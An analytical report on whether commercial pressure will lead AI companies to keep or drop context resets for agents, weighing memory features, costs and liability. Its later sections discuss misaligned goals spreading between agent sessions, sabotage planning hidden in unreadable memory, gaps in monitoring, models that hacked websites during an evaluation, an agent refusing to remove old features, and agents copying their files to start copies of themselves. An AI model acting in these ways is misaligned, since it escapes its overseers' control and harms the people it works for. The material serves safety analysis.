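In the large chatbot experiments, people noticed whether the model remembered them but did not rate it higher when it did. They may react differently when a tool they depend on starts to forget. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes an accidental test of this. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so the model can see why it made each change. On March 26, 2026, Anthropic began deleting older reasoning from sessions that had been idle for over an hour, to make them faster and cheaper to resume. This should have happened once per idle session, but a bug repeated the deletion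 on every turn. Users complained that Claude was forgetful, repeated itself and made odd choices of tools. Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10.

These users lost information in the middle of a task, which is more disruptive than losing it between tasks. Two other changes lowered Claude Code's quality that spring, so the bug did not cause all the complaints. Even so, some buyers notice when an agent forgets what it was doing.

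Posts on the user forum of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, show how people react to losing the agent's memory between sessions. In *Are my memories gone?* (2025), a user had saved a memory every time the AI made a mistake, and could not find these memories after an update. The user called them a "competitive advantage" and reinstalled an older version to get them back. In *Custom modes and memories gone in 2.1*, a user talked of moving to another editor, though mainly because a different feature was missing.

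Two posts can't show how many customers Cursor lost. But these people had put work into their memories and probably minded losing them more than they would have minded never having the feature. A company may therefore find it easier to launch an agent without memory than to remove it later.

### Who supplies agents with memory?

Nearly every major seller of AI assistants offers memory between sessions. In September 2026, Vonk listed it as a feature of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and Perplexity. Microsoft had enabled it by default in its office assistant a year earlier, according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Introduces Copilot Memory* (2025). Mistral's *Memories* says that even Mistral, which had left memory off by default, is replacing its original feature with one that stores a broader range of information.

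Defaults can change quickly, as they did for GitHub's coding assistant. In January 2026, GitHub released Copilot Memory as a preview that customers on paid plans had to turn on. By early March, it had turned the feature on for everyone with an individual Pro or Pro+ plan, though they could still opt out.

Defaults matter because few people change them. When Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default level of reasoning effort that spring, it added notices telling users they could raise it again, but most kept the new default. GitHub's decision probably turned on memory for many developers who would never have looked for it.

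GitHub has been more cautious with organizations. In June, it announced that Copilot could also remember an individual's preferences, such as communication style, and apply them across repositories (*Copilot Memory supports user preferences for Business, Enterprise*, 2026). The memory policy stayed off by default on business plans, and administrators gained tools to export and delete what Copilot had stored about their users. However, organizations that had already enabled memory for facts about their code got the new feature automatically. Stored preferences carry different risks from facts about code, because this kind of memory caused sycophancy and tool-drift in experiments.

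Cursor may be an exception. A staff member told the user with the missing memories that the company had removed the feature intentionally, and explained how to export the memories to a rules file. But in a later reply, in *Memory tool dissapeared*, staff said that the feature still existed. Either way, Cursor was offering memory in March 2026, when *Automations* introduced agents that run on a schedule and have a memory tool for learning from past runs.

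Customers can also add memory themselves by having the harness keep notes on their own computers. A developer that sold only agents that discard context between sessions would therefore lose some business to rivals, and some of its remaining customers would add memory anyway.

### When would a company keep resets?

The fourth premise is about who benefits from safety. Let C be the net cost of resets to the company, B the value of the harm they prevent for everyone, and s the share of that harm the company would otherwise have to bear. A company that considers only its own interests keeps resets if

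C < s × B

C includes lost sales, failed tasks and relearning, minus whatever resets save in tokens and mistakes. If resets save more than they cost, C is negative and the company will use them even if it doesn't care about safety. If C is greater than B, resets cost more than they are worth to society as a whole. Competition does harm when C is less than B but more than s × B, because the company then drops resets that society would benefit from keeping.

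B should count only the harm that a full reset prevents beyond what cheaper measures would. If a weekly wipe already prevents most leaks, a company can't also credit a full reset with preventing those leaks.

GitHub's merge rates give a rough estimate of C. Developers merged about 900 of every 1,000 code changes when GitHub's agent had memory and 830 when it did not. Suppose each of the 70 extra unmerged changes takes an engineer one more hour, at $60 an hour. Discarding memory then costs $4,200 per 1,000 changes, or $4.20 each. A team that requests 50 changes a week would lose $210, roughly 60 times the three or four dollars that relearning costs in tokens.

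The table repeats the calculation for the smaller gains in the coding benchmarks. The last column shows how much harm a reset would have to prevent per change if the company bore only a tenth of that harm.

| Fall in success without memory | Fewer successes per 1,000 | Cost per change | Harm a reset must prevent per change, if s = 0.1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 7 points, as in GitHub's test | 70 | $4.20 | $42 |
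| 2 points | 20 | $1.20 | $12 |
| 1 point | 10 | $0.60 | $6 |

The calculation assumes that GitHub's result applies to other teams, that every merge is a success and that a good context file would recover none of the loss. The hour of extra work is a guess, since some rejected changes need only a second prompt and others take an afternoon. The calculation also treats the customer's loss as the seller's. That is an upper limit, because a rival selling the same agent with memory could charge at most $4.20 more per change.

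At $4.20 per change, 50 changes a week cost about $10,900 a year. A team might pay that to prevent one serious accident a year, such as the loss of its live database, if nothing cheaper would prevent it. The team would bear most of that harm itself, so s is close to 1. Companies would also bear most of the harm from many of the ordinary failures researchers have measured. For example, a company whose agent promises an employee £20,000 in severance pay may have to honour the promise or deal with the dispute.

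Companies bear a much smaller share of the harm that first led safety researchers to propose resets. If a misaligned goal spread among copies of a model, it could harm almost anyone. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report considers dangers that include sabotage at other AI developers and interference with decisions inside major governments. Competition therefore leaves companies with good reasons to prevent leaks and accidents but much weaker reasons to prevent rare harms to outsiders.

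### Does memory lock customers in?

Memory could also be worth more to sellers than to users, if it makes customers reluctant to leave. *How to Divorce Your Chatbot* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026) compares this to social media, where people stayed on a network because their friends were there. Now they may stay with a chatbot because it has learned about their work and worries. A company that discards context gives up this advantage as well as the usefulness of memory, which raises C. Its own customers can leave without losing anything, and a rival's customers would have to give up their chatbot's memory of them to switch.

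So far, this lock-in seems fairly weak. Most major chatbots let people download their conversations, and Google and Meta can import chat files from other services. According to Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude*, people on every plan, including the free one, can import memories from other providers or export them. The Cursor user who had lost so much exported the memories to rules files and found them "almost no different" from the original feature.

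An exported summary may still leave out a lot. Gaertner points out that software assembled the memory log in Google's demonstration of its import tool from remarks scattered over months of chats, and that the log records "less what you said than what a system decided you meant". Jarin and colleagues found that assistants often remember more than their settings display. People who switch assistants may therefore also lose details they didn't know the old one was using.

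Portability also helps agents that discard context, because a person could export the memories saved by one agent, delete the ones they don't want and give the rest to another as a fixed context file. The new agent would start every session with that same file and add nothing to it. This works only if the memory is readable text. Memory stored as numbers that only one company's model can interpret would be much harder to move, which would give a company that wanted to keep its customers a reason to prefer it. Such memory is also harder to inspect for dangerous notes, so keeping customers this way conflicts with safety.

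### What favours discarding context?

Companies already discard some context to improve performance. In *No Reset*, resetting between ordinary tasks did not measurably reduce success for any of the three main models, and it helped DeepSeek v4 Pro considerably. For tasks like these, C could be close to zero or negative.

However, improved performance does not give companies a lasting reason to keep resets. Anthropic dropped resets from its harness when a newer model no longer needed them, and developers can train models to work well without them. Anthropic's engineers simplified the harness by removing one part at a time and checking how the finished application changed. A reset kept for safety would look useless in such a test, because its benefit does not show in the quality of one application. If a company wants resets for safety, it has to record that reason and test the safety benefit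 separately.

Token bills also encourage companies to keep less context, as Anthropic's deletion of old reasoning from idle sessions shows. But a company can save money by shortening the conversation and still keep notes between sessions. The cheapest design is often a short context plus a few lines of memory. Those few lines are enough to preserve a false belief or a changed goal, so pressure to save tokens does not produce the forgetting that safety researchers want.

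Buyers who want no data retention have more influence in the business market than in the consumer market. GitHub's *Global model policy generally available* (2026) announced that any model requiring data retention would be off by default on business plans. This puts providers that retain data at a commercial disadvantage, but it doesn't affect memory stored on the customer's own machines.

Liability could do more, because it changes s directly. If courts made companies pay for half, instead of a tenth, of the harm their agents cause, the harm a reset has to prevent in the GitHub example would fall from $42 to $8.40 per change. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat* (Loomba and Leong, 2026) already discusses the legal questions AI memory raises about privacy, security and compliance.

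An injured person would have to show that something the agent remembered caused the harm, which is easier with detailed records. Anthropic's memory for Managed Agents, for example, logs which agent and session each memory came from and lets developers restore an earlier version. A company could use the same records to find and remove a single dangerous note, so greater liability might lead companies to control memory better instead of discarding it.

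Developers may find resets easiest to accept in the agents they use internally, where commercial pressure is weaker but still present. An agent with access to model weights or security systems does not have to please customers, and the developer would bear much of the harm if something went wrong. In its February report, Anthropic expects a substantial fraction of the catastrophic risk from sabotage to come from use inside the company, where models get the most powerful access first. However, internal agents also help build the next model, so a developer that slows them down with resets may fall behind its rivals.

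Some internal jobs need little memory. A model that checks other agents for signs of misbehaviour can judge many of their actions one at a time. The memoryless monitor that Redwood Research proposes may miss an action that is recognisably bad only in light of earlier work. It may also cost more to run, because it can't reuse the computation the agent has already done. Even so, resetting the monitor has far smaller drawbacks than resetting every agent it watches.

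### Do labs treat forgetting as a safety measure?

Labs could protect resets from commercial pressure by making them part of their safety case, the argument that a model is safe enough to use. Anthropic's February report on Claude Opus 4.6 comes closest to this. In it, Anthropic considers what would happen if the model, while working in Claude Code, came across information that made it pursue a misaligned goal. Anthropic judges that the model would be very unlikely to have the means to cause a catastrophe within a single context window. The model would have to spread the goal to other sessions by editing shared code, sending messages inside the company or persuading users to post something online, and all of these channels are monitored.

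This argument depends on sessions being largely separate, so that a conclusion reached in one does not automatically appear in the others. But monitoring provides the protection, not deleting memory. Another part of the report argues that Opus 4.6 probably can't keep working out a complex sabotage plan without leaving visible signs of its reasoning. An agent that could save the plan in memory people can't read would not have to work it out again, so that argument would weaken as agents gained such memory.

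Monitoring was also incomplete. Anthropic automatically checked at least 10% of most internal users' prompts in Claude Code. For outside customers, it had no monitoring aimed at sabotage and relied on people to report problems.

In April 2026, Anthropic applied the same argument about separate sessions to a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview. It added that misaligned goals could spread through less closely watched channels, such as agents communicating on the open internet. It considered this risk low, partly because few people had access to the model. Competition makes it hard to keep access that limited, since a company normally wants its best models to reach as many customers as possible.

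In his review for Redwood Research, Mallen agrees with Anthropic's overall assessment but criticizes the report for omitting this danger from its later summaries of risk. He notes that the argument also relies on Mythos being poor at carrying out long plans in secret, a limit he expects to disappear soon. He says the other labs' documents he checked do not discuss this kind of spread, so they do not cite a lack of memory as protection against it.

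Anthropic published another risk report in August 2026. Two of its central claims, according to *Anthropic Risk Report* (Zvi, 2026), are that the models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly and that the company would probably detect and limit serious misbehaviour. Zvi doubts that detection is this reliable. In one evaluation, he writes, models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times, including three incidents in which they hacked real websites. Anthropic discovered this only in a later review. If monitors miss problems on that scale, resets would be more valuable as a second line of defence.

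A company could give its agents much more memory without breaking any promise described in these arguments, although it might have to revise its risk assessment.

Labs have not committed to discarding context, but a law could require it. European privacy law doesn't require agents to forget between sessions. A rule that required resets for certain high-risk work would reduce the competitive disadvantage to each company, because its competitors could not offer better memory for that work. The work would still take longer. The rule would also have to define what counts as memory, since an agent can store its conclusions in a codebase or a context file, and customers can build their own memory systems.

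### What if agents learn by changing their weights?

Everything so far assumes that an agent's experience is stored as text outside the model. With continual learning, a model keeps learning after release, in some versions by changing its weights. A developer might train the model every few days on recent conversations and code, so that it can recall them without needing them in its context window. Each new session would still start with an empty history, but the model would have changed.

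In the running example, the agent decides that automated scripts count as users and refuses to remove old features. Training then strengthens that tendency. The company deletes the conversation and every note, but the next session starts with the same tendency, and reviewers have no written record of it to find. If all customers share the updated model, the tendency could reach companies that have never seen the repository.

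Not all training after release works as memory in this way. Redwood Research points out that if people only reward good answers, the model has no intended way to pass particular facts to later copies. The danger is greatest when the training is meant to preserve what the agent experienced.

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* compares this kind of learning to an extra stage of training that nobody has designed with safety in mind. During ordinary training, a developer can remove tasks that reward bad behaviour, but an agent at work learns from whatever its job rewards. The post gives the analogy of people paid by the billable hour, who can become less honest about how they spend their time. Tests before release also become less informative, because the model people use a month later is no longer quite the one the developer tested.

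A developer could undo the learning by returning to an earlier copy of the weights. This kind of reset loses more than deleting one team's notes, because the weights are shared and restoring old ones deletes what the agent learned from every customer. The company would be reluctant to do that every week. A developer could instead keep separate weight changes for each customer, or limit how far the model may move from the tested version. According to the post, a developer could also withhold an update until a monitor has approved the behaviour behind it, with little expected loss of performance.

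Competition will partly determine whether companies adopt such limits. According to the post, they are somewhat unlikely to release agents whose weights can change without limit and in ways nobody can interpret, especially if text memory is good enough for most office work. But the post predicts that open-source developers will eventually release such agents, and commercial developers might follow if the agents proved much more capable. Learning in the weights may be necessary for the hardest work, such as cancer research. A company might then use such agents mainly inside its own laboratories, the same high-stakes settings where it could otherwise most easily accept the drawbacks of resets.

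Text memory also has a disadvantage, because an agent can copy files more easily than it can steal a model's weights. If a few files contain its whole character, the agent could use them to start copies of itself elsewhere. The post still considers unreadable shared memory the greater danger.

Continual learning would also change both sides of the condition for keeping resets. The agent would still know most of what it had learned after its context was cleared, so the company would lose very little work and very few customers. For the same reason, clearing the context would prevent very little harm.
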